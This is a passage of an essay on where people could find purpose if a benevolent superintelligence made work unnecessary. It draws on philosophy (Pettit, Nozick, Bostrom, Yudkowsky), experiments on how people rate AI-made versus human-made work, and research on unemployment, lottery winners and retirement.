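The objection also doesn't show how people would feel. Pettit says people can be dominated without knowing it. He contrasts domination with what the philosopher Niko Kolodny calls subordination, which exists only if people are aware of the difference in power. Kolodny also thinks only human beings can subordinate one another, so on his view a machine couldn't make the settlers its inferiors. Sparrow expects people to feel the AI's power anyway, and to try to please it as dogs and cats please their owners. But that would depend on how it used its power. Patients would have a reason to flatter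 a superintelligence that decided each case as it came up, but they would gain nothing by flattering one that never made exceptions.

Luck questions whether people should want as much freedom as possible. He imagines a future in which humanity becomes so corrupt that it decides to destroy any alien civilization that might threaten its luxuries. He thinks an AI that could stop this would be better than one that couldn't, even though it would dominate humanity. In a smaller example, which could arise in the settlement, he says it would be wrong to stop a parent from scolding a child slightly too harshly, but right to stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette.

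### Tasks left to people by God

Luck also points out that if Sparrow is right that we shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist because it would dominate us, then we shouldn't want God to exist either. Some people would accept that conclusion. The philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote in *The Last Word* (1997) that he hopes there is no God. But many others hope or believe there is one, and don't feel that this makes their lives worse.

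These believers already live in something like the post-instrumental condition. A nun who nurses the dying may believe that God could heal all her patients instantly. She rarely concludes that her work is pointless, and she may think it is the most meaningful work she could do. Her case is strong evidence that people can find a task meaningful even when they know somebody else could immediately do it better.

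Some theologians have defended God's inaction with arguments that could also defend the clinic. John Hick, in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), argued that people need real difficulty and danger to develop good characters. He also thought that God keeps his existence from being too obvious so that people can respond to him freely, much as Tegmark's AI stays hidden. Richard Swinburne, in *Providence and the Problem of Evil* (1998), argued that God gives people real responsibility for one another, so they must be able to fail. He added that being of use is a benefit to people who suffer, because their suffering gives others the chance to help. A settler with a long migraine might not be grateful for this benefit, and many people have lost their faith because they found such arguments unconvincing.

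The comparison is weaker in other ways. The nun thinks God wants her help and that her work is part of his plan for the world. If the superintelligence left rashes to the clinic only to give the nurses something to do, their work would serve no larger plan. Hick's God also leaves people problems for their own good, but he does it to make them better people, not just to keep them busy. Many believers also expect God to compensate their patients after death for their suffering, which the superintelligence doesn't promise to do.

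God's help is also much less visible than the superintelligence's. The nun doesn't see God building houses or curing everyone in the next ward. She may pray for a patient to recover, but she doesn't expect him to be well by morning just because she asked. The settlement's nurse sees the superintelligence cure fatal illnesses every week and knows it could cure her own patients just as easily. She might find this much harder to ignore than the nun finds God's power.

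Some nurses lose their faith and still find their work meaningful, but this may not show that people would also adjust to a superintelligence. A superintelligence would give nurses less reason to think their patients depend on them, whereas losing faith in God gives them, if anything, more reason, because they no longer think anyone else could save their patients.

### Limits that people don't know about

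A superintelligence could avoid reminding people of its power by hiding, as Tegmark's "protector god" does to preserve their feeling of control. But this would mislead them, and how much would depend on what the AI did in secret. If it never intervened, the clinic's staff would be wrong only in thinking that nobody could do better. If it secretly stood ready to correct any failure, they would also be wrong about how much their work mattered.

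In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky considers the idea of lying to people about how reliable the AI's help is, so that they keep making an effort. He rejects it because he wants to steer his own life, not just believe that he does. Pettit counts deceiving people about their options as interference. A hidden AI would therefore interfere with its patients, because they can't ask for a cure they don't know exists.

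The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known test of whether people mind being deceived. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. You could feel that you were writing a great novel without knowing that you weren't. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life, partly because they want to do things and not just have the experience of doing them.

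In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (Weijers 2014), 84% of people asked a version of Nozick's question said they wouldn't connect to the machine. But they may have refused partly because they didn't want to give up the lives they already had.

In *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?*, De Brigard (2010) tested this by reversing the question. He told students to imagine learning that they had been in an experience machine all along, and asked whether they would stay or return to reality. When he said nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay. When he said they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, 87% did. Even when he said they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco, 50% did.

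Weijers tried to remove the effect of people's attachment to their existing lives by asking them about a stranger. The stranger had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had enjoyed the machine more. When asked which life would be best for him from then on, 55% of participants chose the machine.

These results suggest that attachment to the status quo explains some, but probably not all, of people's refusal. In De Brigard's study, 54% of those who knew nothing about their real lives chose to leave the only life they remembered. Weijers changed several things at once, and people may care less about reality when choosing for a stranger. De Brigard's groups were small, and no participant in either study had to live with their choice.

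De Brigard's and Weijers's results are still relevant to a hidden superintelligence. If the settlers found out about it after thirty years, many might choose to keep the clinic going because by then it would be their life, but that wouldn't show they would have agreed to the arrangement at the start. A clinic with real patients is also much less of an illusion than Nozick's tank, so people might object to it less. But they might also feel betrayed, which De Brigard's and Weijers's questions didn't measure.

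### Whether people can leave

If people know about the limits, letting them leave is a good test of whether they accept the limits. Suppose a ferry leaves the settlement every morning for a town across the bay where the superintelligence does everything people ask. Anyone who doesn't take it has, in a sense, chosen to stay.

But the ferry also makes the settlement's difficulties less serious, since a patient with a migraine could take it and be cured by lunchtime. Yudkowsky worries that people who are sure of help will stop using their own strength. He compares them to children with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, though he says not all such children turn out badly. People who leave also affect those who stay. If the three best builders move to the town, winning the race becomes easier but less worthwhile, and if half the doctors leave, the remaining patients get worse care.

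Without the ferry, the difficulties would still be real, but the settlement would be a kind of prison. Even if the founders had agreed to this, their grandchildren would not have agreed to it. A nurse who might have loved her work if she had chosen it could come to hate it because she wasn't allowed to leave.

The settlers could compromise by making people wait. If patients had to give four weeks' notice before going to the AI, and all did so the day they fell ill, the result would be the same as under the partial backstop that starts after four weeks. The staff would still spare patients some illness, and nobody would be trapped for long. Or the settlers could let people leave for good at any time but not go back and forth, so a builder couldn't spend the night in the town whenever her hands hurt.

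Amish congregations similarly agree on rules about which technologies their members may use, and young people decide for themselves whether to be baptized. By most estimates, more than 80% join, even though they can see their neighbours' cars and televisions. This suggests that people can freely choose a life with limits on convenience. But leaving is harder than it looks, because Amish children usually finish school at about fourteen and people who leave after baptism may be shunned by their families. The Amish also believe that God wants them to live this way, and their farms and workshops actually support them.

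The ferry causes the fewest problems for the race, since a builder who leaves in March misses only the race. It causes more problems for raising children, because parents decide whether their children go or stay. The settlement could let children choose for themselves when they grow up, as the Amish do, but by then they would already have been taught by people instead of the machine.

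## Finding activities whose value depends on a person doing them

People can run a clinic or win a boat race only if a superintelligence holds back, and somebody has to decide that it will. Other activities need no such decision. If a man insults his sister, a machine could write her a beautiful message, but only he can give her the apology she wants. If much of life is like this, people may not need many reserved activities.

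### What an AI could and couldn't take over

An AI could explain to the brother why his remark hurt and suggest what to say. But it couldn't be sorry on his behalf, and his sister may care more about whether he's sorry than about how he words the apology.

In February 2023, an office at Vanderbilt University used ChatGPT to write a letter consoling students after a mass shooting at another university. Many people were upset, and the university apologized. A commentary by the Prindle Institute (2023), an ethics centre, points out that the letter wasn't insincere and its wording wasn't objectionable. People were probably bothered because a letter of sympathy implies that somebody has stopped to think about them.

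*Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* (Claessens, Veitch and Everett, 2025) reports six studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people who used AI for various tasks. Participants minded the use of AI much less for computer code and schedules than for apologies, love letters and wedding vows. They thought people who used it for personal messages were lazier, less caring and less trustworthy, even if those people were honest about it and gave good reasons. A University of Guelph commentary on the research adds that nobody needs a human to type a company's shipping notification, but that messages between friends are different.

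The value of a handmade gift depends on a person making it only if the recipient cares who made it. A machine could knit a woman a warmer scarf than her grandson can, and she should take the machine's if she only wants to keep warm. But if she likes her grandson's scarf because he spent his evenings on it, a machine can't replace it, even with an exact copy.

Promises also differ in whether the person who made them has to carry them out personally. If a man promises his neighbour that her fence will be mended by Friday, he can let a machine mend it, but if he promises a dying friend that he will visit her father every month, he has to go himself.

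A machine could do most of the work of raising a child, including feeding, teaching and watching over the child at night, but it couldn't make it true that the child's mother had wanted to spend her time that way.

Worship may be the clearest case for people who believe in it. As the Astral Codex Ten review of *Deep Utopia* says, robots can't go to church for us at Easter or fast for us on Yom Kippur. An atheist might similarly honor a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. But the reviewer worries that vastly more intelligent people might find out for certain which religion, if any, is true. Worship would lose its point if none were, and might feel like a chore if one were. He also asks how people could pray if they had no unmet needs. They could still give thanks, but a religion without faith or mystery might not appeal to people as it does now.

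The reviewer also notes that Bostrom barely mentions politics, which some philosophers have considered the highest human activity. An AI could draft better laws than any parliament. It might predict everyone's vote so accurately that it could announce the result without holding an election. People would then live under the laws they would have chosen, without having taken part in choosing them. Still, one vote in a large country almost never changes a result, so most citizens would have to value taking part in itself. They would also have to trust the superintelligence not to overrule them.

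### How one person's wish gives another a reason

Bostrom's reply about sociocultural entanglement relies on wishes like the sister's. On Clearer Thinking, he explained it with two people, A and B. A cares about B and wants B's wishes to come true, and B wishes that A would personally do a certain thing. A then has a real purpose, because only A can fulfill that wish.

The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, gave the example of a wedding speech. Suppose Ben asks his friend Ann to speak at his wedding. An AI could write a funnier speech, but Ben wants to hear what Ann has to say about him. If she secretly reads out the AI's speech, Ben may be delighted, but he won't have got what he asked for.

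Unlike a golfer, who makes up her goal or takes it from the rules of golf, Ann gets her goal of writing the speech from Ben, who will be disappointed if she doesn't bother. Her case is a good answer to Yudkowsky's argument, which assumes that nobody needs a person to do a task that an AI could do better. An AI can't give Ben a speech written by Ann, whether it abstains or offers a backstop.

Bostrom thinks traditions can give people reasons in the same way. If a village built robots to perform its harvest dance, the villagers would no longer be keeping up their tradition. He adds that the beauty of an act often depends on who did it and why.

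However, a wedding speech takes a few evenings, and a monthly visit leaves most of the month free. A nurse who loses her job loses forty hours a week in which people needed her. Apologies and speeches matter a lot to the people involved, but they wouldn't fill that time. Raising a child would, at least for some years, and a tradition that required daily practice might too.

### Whether being wanted is circular

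The *Book Review* calls some of Bostrom's solutions "a little gimmicky". In its example, one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest. The climber can now make a difference by preventing the sadness, and the first person has made a difference by giving the climber a purpose. This looks circular, since each is needed only because the other wants to be needed.

Bostrom says you could give a friend a purpose by arranging things so that you would be happier if the friend did a certain thing. He concedes that this simple version is "a bit hokey perhaps", but thinks subtler versions are common.

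The charge is fair against the Everest pledge, which creates a need only so that the climber can meet it. If there were no pledge and the climber stayed at home, neither the climber nor the pledger would lose anything except the scheme itself.

Ben, by contrast, wants Ann to speak because she has known him since they were six, not because she needs something to do. He would still want her to speak if she already had plenty to do. So one test for circularity is whether the wish would remain if the other person didn't need a purpose.

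Many real requests fall somewhere in between. A grandmother may ask her grandson to fix her phone partly because she knows he likes to feel useful. Most people would think this was kind of her. But if machines could fix everything, he might start to suspect that she made all her requests out of kindness, which would make it hard for him to feel needed.

Bostrom's defenders can reply that friendship already works this way. Two friends want each other's company and may be unable to say what it is for, but few people conclude from this that friendship is a trick.

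This seems right, but friendship now also has a practical side. Friends help each other move house and drive each other to hospital, and many of them met at work. If machines did all the moving and driving, friendships would have to depend on people's affection for and interest in one another. Some already do, but we don't know how close people would be if they never needed practical help from each other.

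### Experiments on work by people and by AI

Bostrom's argument works only if people keep wanting things from one another that a machine could make just as well. Psychologists have studied a related question by showing people the same work with different labels.

Early results were mixed. In *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), Raj, Berg and Seamans had ChatGPT write stories and poems, then told some readers that ChatGPT had written them and others that "an author" or "a poet" had. The label made no significant difference to how 1,383 people rated the stories. Among 1,342 people who read a poem, those told a poet had written it rated it higher, but only by 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations. The difference came mostly from poems in the first person, which suggested that readers objected to a machine imitating human experience.

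The same researchers then ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people and got more consistent results. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that ratings fell by an average of 6.2% when readers learned that AI was involved. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the researchers tried to eliminate the drop by changing the narrator's perspective, replacing human characters with aliens and robots, and giving the AI a name and a gender. None of these changes reliably reduced it, and ratings fell just as much when a person had used AI as a tool. The best explanation the researchers found was that readers thought the writing was less authentic.

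A smaller experiment didn't find the effect. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories by the AI model Claude. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.72 with a human author's name, 4.52 with Claude's and 4.37 with no author. These differences could easily be due to chance. But the gap between the human and AI labels is about 0.14 standard deviations, much the same as for the 2023 poems. The experiment was too small to detect an effect of that size, so it doesn't really contradict the larger studies.

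People typically guessed that the story took about 148 minutes to write when the label credited the human author, and 6 minutes when it credited Claude. Readers who thought a story had taken longer tended to enjoy it more.

*Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (de Rooij, 2025) combined the results of earlier experiments. Labeling a work as AI-made had a small negative effect on how people perceived and enjoyed it, and a moderate negative effect on how meaningful or creative they thought it was. The results varied a lot between studies. *Bias against AI art is so deep* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was stronger online than in laboratories and galleries, and that it nearly vanished in some settings.

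All these experiments used work by strangers. A reader has no particular reason to want a story from "J. Taylor", the human author's name in Todasco and Cesare's experiment, but Ben has good reason to want a speech from Ann. We may therefore learn little from the small effects about gifts and apologies between people who know each other. The effects are more discouraging for anyone who hopes to find purpose in writing novels for the public, since a 6% advantage wouldn't help much if the machine's novels were far better.

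### If nobody can tell the difference

People already have trouble telling pictures made by humans from pictures made by AI. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was by a human or an AI. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

People were also 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite, and this was just as true of the AI's pictures. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite. Many people may therefore want human art but be perfectly happy with AI art if they don't know an AI made it.

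People can reasonably prefer something made by a person even when they can't tell it from a machine's work. A widow whose wedding ring was stolen might not want an exact copy, even if no jeweller could tell them apart, because her husband never gave her the copy. But she has to know which ring she has. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of suspicion in online book reviews, cites research in which people trusted AI-written text less when they believed they were reading a mix of AI and human writing. If anything might be a machine's work, honest writers may fall under suspicion too.

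This is a smaller problem between people who know each other. The grandmother can watch her grandson knit, and the brother can apologize in person. A trustworthy superintelligence could also keep a record of who made what.

The preference might also fade as people grow up with AI. De Rooij found a weaker bias among younger people and compares resistance to AI art with early resistance to photography, which people later accepted as art. But the experiments he combined date from 2017 to 2024, too short a period to show whether young people will care more about human authorship as they get older.

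Bostrom himself wonders whether feeling that one should spend time with real people is just a hang-up of "old fogies". A different *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*, on LessWrong, argues that he relies too much on the values of his own culture, which may not last. This objection has some force against harvest dances and handmade scarves, since traditions often die out. It is harder to imagine a generation that wouldn't care who apologized to them. Parents still put their children's drawings on the fridge, even though children have had factory-made toys for well over a century.

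### AI companions and people without close ties

People might also want less from one another if an AI were better company. Greenberg said a friend of his would rather talk about her problems with an AI than with some of her other friends, though she still preferred talking to him. He wondered whether she would still prefer him in a year.

Research on comforting people gives him some reason to worry. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked people to imagine painful situations, such as a father's sudden death, and to choose between a sympathetic reply from a human and one from an AI. In three studies they chose the human 57%, 58% and 62% of the time, but they rated the AI's replies higher and thought more effort had gone into them. When the researchers used better human replies, some by trained crisis responders,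 the AI's lead in ratings shrank from nearly one point on a seven-point scale to about a fifth of a point.

So people preferred a human overall, but chose the AI in about two-fifths of cases. The humans were strangers here too, and people might choose differently if the alternative to the AI were their own sister.

People seem to value a response more when they believe it comes from a human. The Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) summarizes nine studies with more than 6,000 people, who rated identical messages as more supportive and authentic when they thought a human had sent them. The Jerusalem Post's *Study* reports that some were willing to wait days for a human's reply instead of getting a chatbot's at once. But this preference may be too weak to outweigh a machine's better responses. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as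 more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which people felt equally heard by humans and AI when they knew which one was responding.

But people want more than comfort from their friends. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* cites the philosopher Kreitmair's distinction between expressing empathy and recognizing each other as people with responsibilities. For example, if a woman's friend forgets her birthday, the friend has let her down, even if an AI remembers it.

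Greenberg also said that talking to an AI would lose much of its meaning for him if the AI had no experiences. Bostrom suspects that people would stop thinking about this once they got used to AI companions, and adds that some of these companions might be conscious. A conscious companion might want its owner's company, which would give him a reason to come home. But if its designers made it lonely so that he would feel needed, this would repeat the problem with the Everest pledge. It would be worse for anyone who found out, and possibly for the companion.

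A person without close ties, such as a widower whose friends have died and whose children don't call, may have nobody who wants him in particular to do anything. He could join the boat race or work at the clinic, but he can't just decide to be somebody's oldest friend. If people relied on sociocultural entanglement for purpose, those who already had large families and many friends might therefore have the most of it.

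Losing work could make this worse, since work is the only place some people are expected in the morning. Chapman (2026) is more hopeful in *Meaning after an AI eucatastrophe*. He thinks only a minority of people find their work itself meaningful, many others just enjoy the company, and people could recreate that company in an improved form of village life. A choir short of basses would be glad to have the widower even if nobody there had met him. Joining would help him less if the choir already had enough basses and took him only out of kindness.

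### The settlement's children

We can find which parts of raising and teaching the settlement's children need a person by asking what would be lost if the superintelligence did them at least as well.

A nine-year-old who can't do fractions mainly wants to understand them. If the superintelligence explains them more clearly than her teacher, she loses little, though the teacher may lose a sense of purpose. But if she comes last in a children's boat race and looks for her father on the beach, a machine can't take his place, even if it said exactly the right thing, because she wants her father.

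The value of parenting often depends on a person doing it, but the value of classroom teaching rarely does. Exceptions include a grandfather who wants to pass on the knots his own grandfather taught him, and a teacher whose good opinion a pupil has worked all year to earn. But a rule that only people may teach fractions would mostly benefit teachers and leave children worse off.

The circularity charge is weakest with small children, because a toddler who screams for his mother isn't doing it to give her a purpose. But his wish for her in particular grows because she feeds him and comes when he cries, and a machine could do both without getting tired. Winston Churchill saw little of his parents as a boy and was devoted to his nanny. If the superintelligence did all the feeding and comforting, the settlement's toddlers might scream for it instead.

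This gives the settlers a better reason to reserve for themselves some of the care that a machine could provide well. A parent becomes irreplaceable to a child partly by spending years doing things that others could do. This applies much more to nights and mealtimes than to schoolwork, so the settlers could let the superintelligence teach fractions and still get up themselves when the baby cries.

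## Comparing with people who do not need to work

Many adults feel needed because of their jobs. A superintelligence that made jobs unnecessary could take that feeling away, and money wouldn't replace it. Plenty of people already live without a job or have enough money not to need one. None of them live alongside a superintelligence, but their lives are better evidence of how people would fare without work than novels or opinion polls. Chan and colleagues review research on several such groups, some of which do far better than others.

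### What a job gives people besides money

The classic study of life without work took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. The psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues went there the following year and found that in about three-quarters of the families, nobody had a job. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library no longer charged them, and many men stopped wearing watches. Women had lost factory jobs too, but they still had households to run, so their days changed less.

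Jahoda later argued that a job has five "latent" benefits besides the wage. It structures the day and week, brings people into contact with others outside their family, gives them status and an identity, and keeps them active. It also gives them a collective purpose, which Paul, Scholl and colleagues describe in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* as the sense of being useful to other people. Yudkowsky thinks the Culture's humans lack something close to this. According to Bähr et al. (2022), Jahoda thought unemployed people don't even enjoy their leisure, because they become discouraged and lose their self-respect.

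The psychologist David Fryer thought most of the harm of unemployment comes from losing the wage. People who can't pay their bills can't plan ahead, and they lose control over their lives. Marienthal was very poor after the factory closed, so its misery fits his explanation as well as Jahoda's. A benevolent superintelligence could easily give everyone money but would find it harder to make them useful, so the outlook is much better if Fryer is right.

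The psychologists Creed and Macintyre tested both explanations on unemployed people in Australia. According to Chan and colleagues, financial strain was the best predictor of wellbeing, but status, time structure and collective purpose also predicted it. Social contact and regular activity did not. Creed and Macintyre questioned people only once, so they couldn't tell what caused what. People who are already depressed may fall behind on their bills and lose their routine.

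If the Australian pattern is causal, making everyone rich would remove the largest source of distress but leave people short of status, structure and purpose. A reserved activity could easily provide structure, since even a pointless task can have fixed hours. Making people feel useful would be harder, especially if the superintelligence would step in when they failed.

The result for social contact is surprising, because Chapman and others think many people like work for the company of others. But in European studies that the review cites, unemployed people often saw their friends and family as much as workers did, or more. They mainly dropped out of clubs and outings that they couldn't afford. PsyPost's *New research uncovers the psychology burden of being unemployed* (2019) describes a study in which unemployed people who found jobs did gain social contact and collective purpose, and their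 distress and money worries fell. Because these changes came together, it is hard to say which of them relieved the distress.

### Unemployment with and without poverty

Unemployed people were found to be in much the same daily mood as workers, but *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) explains that they felt sadder than workers did during similar activities, and only their extra leisure made up for it.

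What Works Wellbeing's *Wellbeing and employment* (2021), which uses a large British population survey, reports that unemployed people are less happy, more anxious, less satisfied with their lives and less sure of their purpose than workers.

Comparing unemployed people with workers can mislead, because people who are ill or unhappy may be more likely to lose their jobs. But *Modes of Employment and Identity* (Hetschko and Schöb, 2017) notes that life satisfaction is also much lower during unemployment when researchers follow the same people over time. Plant closures are better evidence still, because one worker's illness or unhappiness doesn't cause a plant to close. In a Danish study of closures, workers who lost their jobs were 79% more likely to die that year, even though Denmark has a generous welfare state.

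Money still helps people who lose their jobs. During the recession that began in 2008, plant closures increased depression almost four times as much among American workers as among Europeans, who have stronger safety nets. Americans with savings coped better than those without, but Europeans with savings did not. Americans and Europeans also have different attitudes to work, so safety nets may not explain the whole gap. A superintelligence could provide a better safety net than any government, but the Danish deaths suggest that a safety net alone wouldn't protect everyone.

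### Lottery winners and heirs

Lottery winners may no longer need a wage, but they can still keep their jobs. In the American and Swedish surveys that Chan and colleagues review, 85% to 89% of winners kept working, which suggests that most people want to work even when they don't have to.

One of the American figures, 85.5%, comes from *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*, by Arvey, Harpaz and Liao, who wrote to winners in Ohio and Iowa. Only 16% of the people they reached replied, and the final sample had 117 people, who had won $3.63 million on average. The 100 who kept working had won an average of $2.59 million, so the 17 who quit must have averaged nearly $10 million. People who considered work central to their lives were less likely to quit, especially if they had won a lot.

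Arvey and colleagues also cite two earlier surveys by the sociologist H. Roy Kaplan. In one, published in 1985, only 11% of winners quit. In the other, from 1978, nearly 80% of people who won a million dollars quit, compared with about a quarter of those who won $50,000. The results are hard to reconcile, but people with enough money for the rest of their lives may quit at a much higher rate than the usual figure.

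Winners who keep their jobs may also work less. Furaker and Hedenus (2009), in *Gambling Windfall Decisions*, surveyed Swedish winners and found that fewer than 12% had quit, but about 24% had taken unpaid full-time leave and 16% had cut their hours. 62% had made none of these changes.

Tax records avoid the problem that many lottery winners don't answer surveys. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2015) compared Swedish players who had the same chance of winning each prize, so only luck decided who won more. For every million kronor (about $140,000) they won, winners earned roughly 80,000 kronor less over the next ten years, mostly because they worked fewer hours.

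American lottery winners cut back on work more. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) found that earnings fell by about 11% among 90,731 winners, partly because some stopped working. But half of the winners had won $68,000 or less before tax, so most still needed a wage.

Heirs respond in a similar way. In *Inheritance and Labor Supply*, Brülhart, Eyquem and colleagues (2026) examined 135,150 inheritances in the Swiss canton of Bern. Heirs of all ages earned less after inheriting, and the drop was largest between 55 and 64. Among those aged 60 to 64, early retirement accounted for the entire drop. One reason for the age difference is that a sixty-year-old needs less money to last until her pension than a thirty-year-old does. She can also tell people that she has retired, while a thirty-year-old who stops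 working may have to explain herself.

Lottery winners and heirs are good evidence that many people want some work even when they don't need the money, though often less than they had before. They are weaker evidence that people want work that is of no use to anyone. A 64-year-old bus driver who had won $20 million told Arvey and colleagues that it wouldn't affect his work habits, but his passengers still needed to get to work. He might feel differently if a superintelligence could take them there faster and he drove an empty bus.

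### Chosen and forced retirement

Most retired people do well without a job. In several large American surveys that Chan and colleagues cite, over 90% of retirees are satisfied with their lives. What Works Wellbeing reports that retired people in Britain are happier, more satisfied and less anxious than workers, even after adjusting for other differences.

The psychologist Mo Wang followed people through retirement and found that about 70% showed little change in wellbeing. About 25% got worse and then recovered, and about 5% steadily improved, often after leaving a stressful or unhappy job. He found no group that got worse and stayed worse. But his samples included only people who lived for about eight years after retiring, so he may have missed some who did badly.

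The results are a little worse for felt meaning. On average, retired people score slightly lower on eudaimonic wellbeing, which includes a sense of purpose. But people who leave physically demanding jobs with little autonomy often gain a sense of purpose. For them, being free to decide what to do all day may have mattered more than being needed at work.

Between 20% and 30% of retired people say they had to retire, for example because they were ill, lost their job or had to care for a relative. These people report worse physical and mental wellbeing than those who retired by choice, even when researchers adjust for health, income and other differences. Chan and colleagues think choice explains much of the contrast between retired and unemployed people. They cite a similar study of mothers, in which the worst off were those who stayed at home but wanted a job. These mothers did worse even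 than those who worked because they needed the money but would have preferred to be at home.

But these are correlations. An illness bad enough to end a career can do harm that survey questions about health don't capture. And a mother may want a job because she is unhappy at home, rather than being unhappy because she can't have one. Still, if choice matters as much as Chan and colleagues think, an AI that let people stop working when they were ready would do less harm than one that made all their jobs pointless overnight.

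People may also dislike depending on someone else for everything. Married men, for example, are more distressed when they depend entirely on their wives' income than when the couple earn about the same. This might be because people expect husbands to earn. If everybody depended on a superintelligence, a man couldn't feel he was failing to do what other husbands did.

### Unemployed people who reach retirement age

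Hetschko and colleagues separated the effect of being without work from the shame of it by studying what happened when people retired. They used a German survey that questioned the same people every year from 1984 to 2009. Life satisfaction stayed about the same on average when people with jobs retired, but it rose substantially when long-term unemployed people did, although they had no more free time than before and their income hardly changed. Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014) gives the gain as about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly twice what newlyweds gain.

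The researchers explain this with a theory by the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton. Part of how well off people are depends on what they consume, including leisure. The other part, called identity utility, depends on how well they meet the norms for their social group. People of working age face a "norm to work", but people of retirement age don't. If I stands for identity utility, then:

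I(working age, unemployed) < I(working age, employed) = I(retirement age, not working)

A man who has been out of work for years is on the left of this formula until he retires, when he moves to the right. He may spend his days exactly as before, but he and his neighbours no longer think he is doing something wrong by not working, so his identity utility rises. A woman who retires from a job moves from the middle to the right, and her identity utility stays the same.

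Retirement could also help the man by sparing him job applications and rejections, and a pension may feel more secure than unemployment benefits even if it pays the same. Marginal Revolution quotes the suggestion that hope keeps unemployed people unhappy, and retirement ends the hope of finding a job.

But two further results support the explanation based on norms. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb report in a separate summary of the research that men gained more than women, as we would expect if men are under more pressure to have a job. A wider European study found that depression fell by 23% when people passed their country's early retirement age, although government payments and social activities did not increase significantly.

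The gain was even larger when people hadn't brought about their own retirement. This counts against the view that choice matters most. An unemployed person who doesn't choose when to retire can still benefit, because retirement changes what others expect of him.

The German study is a problem for part of Yudkowsky's argument. Unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives after they retired, even though nobody needed them more than before. Much of their earlier dissatisfaction may therefore have come from feeling that they ought to have a job, and a world without jobs could remove that feeling. But the study measured life satisfaction, so Yudkowsky could still be right that people who aren't needed find less meaning in what they do.

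In *The need for work*, Paul and Batinic (2009) found some support for both ideas in a survey of 998 Germans. People with jobs, including unskilled manual workers, reported more time structure, social contact, collective purpose and activity than retired people, students and homemakers did. The two groups didn't differ significantly in status. If retired people have less of four of Jahoda's benefits but are as satisfied as workers, status may matter more for life satisfaction than the other four. But retired people do seem to feel less useful than workers.

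### Places where many people have no job

If the norm to work causes much of the harm, unemployment should hurt less where it is common. In Britain, the gap in wellbeing between workers and unemployed people is smaller in regions with more unemployment, and Hetschko and colleagues cite similar results from Australia, South Africa and Germany. According to Chan and colleagues, unemployment also hurts less when a person's partner or the other adults in their household are out of work.

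Another study measured the norm to work by how a region voted in a referendum on cutting unemployment benefits. Where fewer people supported the cuts, the gap between workers and unemployed people was smaller. This measure doesn't depend on how many people in the region have jobs, though a region's politics may differ from its neighbours' in many ways.

The gap can also narrow because workers feel worse. Some worry about losing their jobs when people around them lose theirs, and some stay in bad jobs because they can't find better ones. Unemployed people may feel less ashamed where local unemployment is high, but in the Danish study of plant closures, losing a job raised the death rate more in those places.

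Marienthal is also a reason not to expect too much from changed norms. Being out of work was normal there, since most families had nobody in work, but the villagers were still unhappy. However, they were poor and had spent their lives in a society that expected them to work. People who grew up in a rich society without jobs might feel very differently. The worst case may be a transition in which AI takes only some people's jobs, because those without jobs would still live among neighbours who thought they should have one.

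### Volunteering and mental sharpness

Many retired people replace some of what they got from work by volunteering. In the studies Chan and colleagues review, older volunteers have higher life satisfaction, a stronger sense of purpose and better health. They benefit more if they do a variety of things and feel appreciated. Volunteering for as little as one hour a week is associated with better wellbeing, and doing more than two hours adds little.

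If one or two hours of volunteering a week is enough, people may not need to replace all the hours they spent being useful at work. A monthly visit to a friend's father or an evening spent on a wedding speech might then do more good than we would expect from so little time. But volunteers usually have other things in their lives, so two hours a week might not be enough for someone with nothing else to do.

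Most of the evidence on volunteering is correlational, though Chan and colleagues also cite a follow-up to a trial that randomly assigned retired people to volunteer. Healthy and cheerful people may be more likely to volunteer, and people who become ill may stop. Hobbies, especially active ones, are also associated with better mental health, but this evidence has the same problem, since someone with bad knees and low spirits is less likely to join a walking club.

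The evidence that retirement harms memory and thinking is stronger. Rohwedder and Willis compared countries with different pension rules, which affect when people retire but don't depend on any one person's health or mental sharpness. They found that early retirement led to a significant decline in cognitive ability, and later studies in the United States and Britain found the same. Comparisons between countries can still go wrong if, for example, their older people had different schooling, but this is better evidence than comparing retired people with workers.

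People can be content without a job while their mental abilities decline. Measures of daily feeling or life satisfaction alone wouldn't detect this. A superintelligence might be able to prevent the decline with medicine, in which case people wouldn't need demanding activities to stay sharp. Until it could, the decline would be a practical reason to keep some difficult tasks for people, though a hard puzzle might serve as well as a useful job.

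### What carries over to a world without useful work

Bostrom's cheerful examples included retired people, and an obvious objection is that they had already done their share of work. The German study gives some reason to think this matters less than it seems. Long unemployment just before retirement did not make people less satisfied once they had retired, so they don't seem to have needed a successful end to their careers to enjoy retirement. But they had usually worked at some point, so the study doesn't fully answer the objection.

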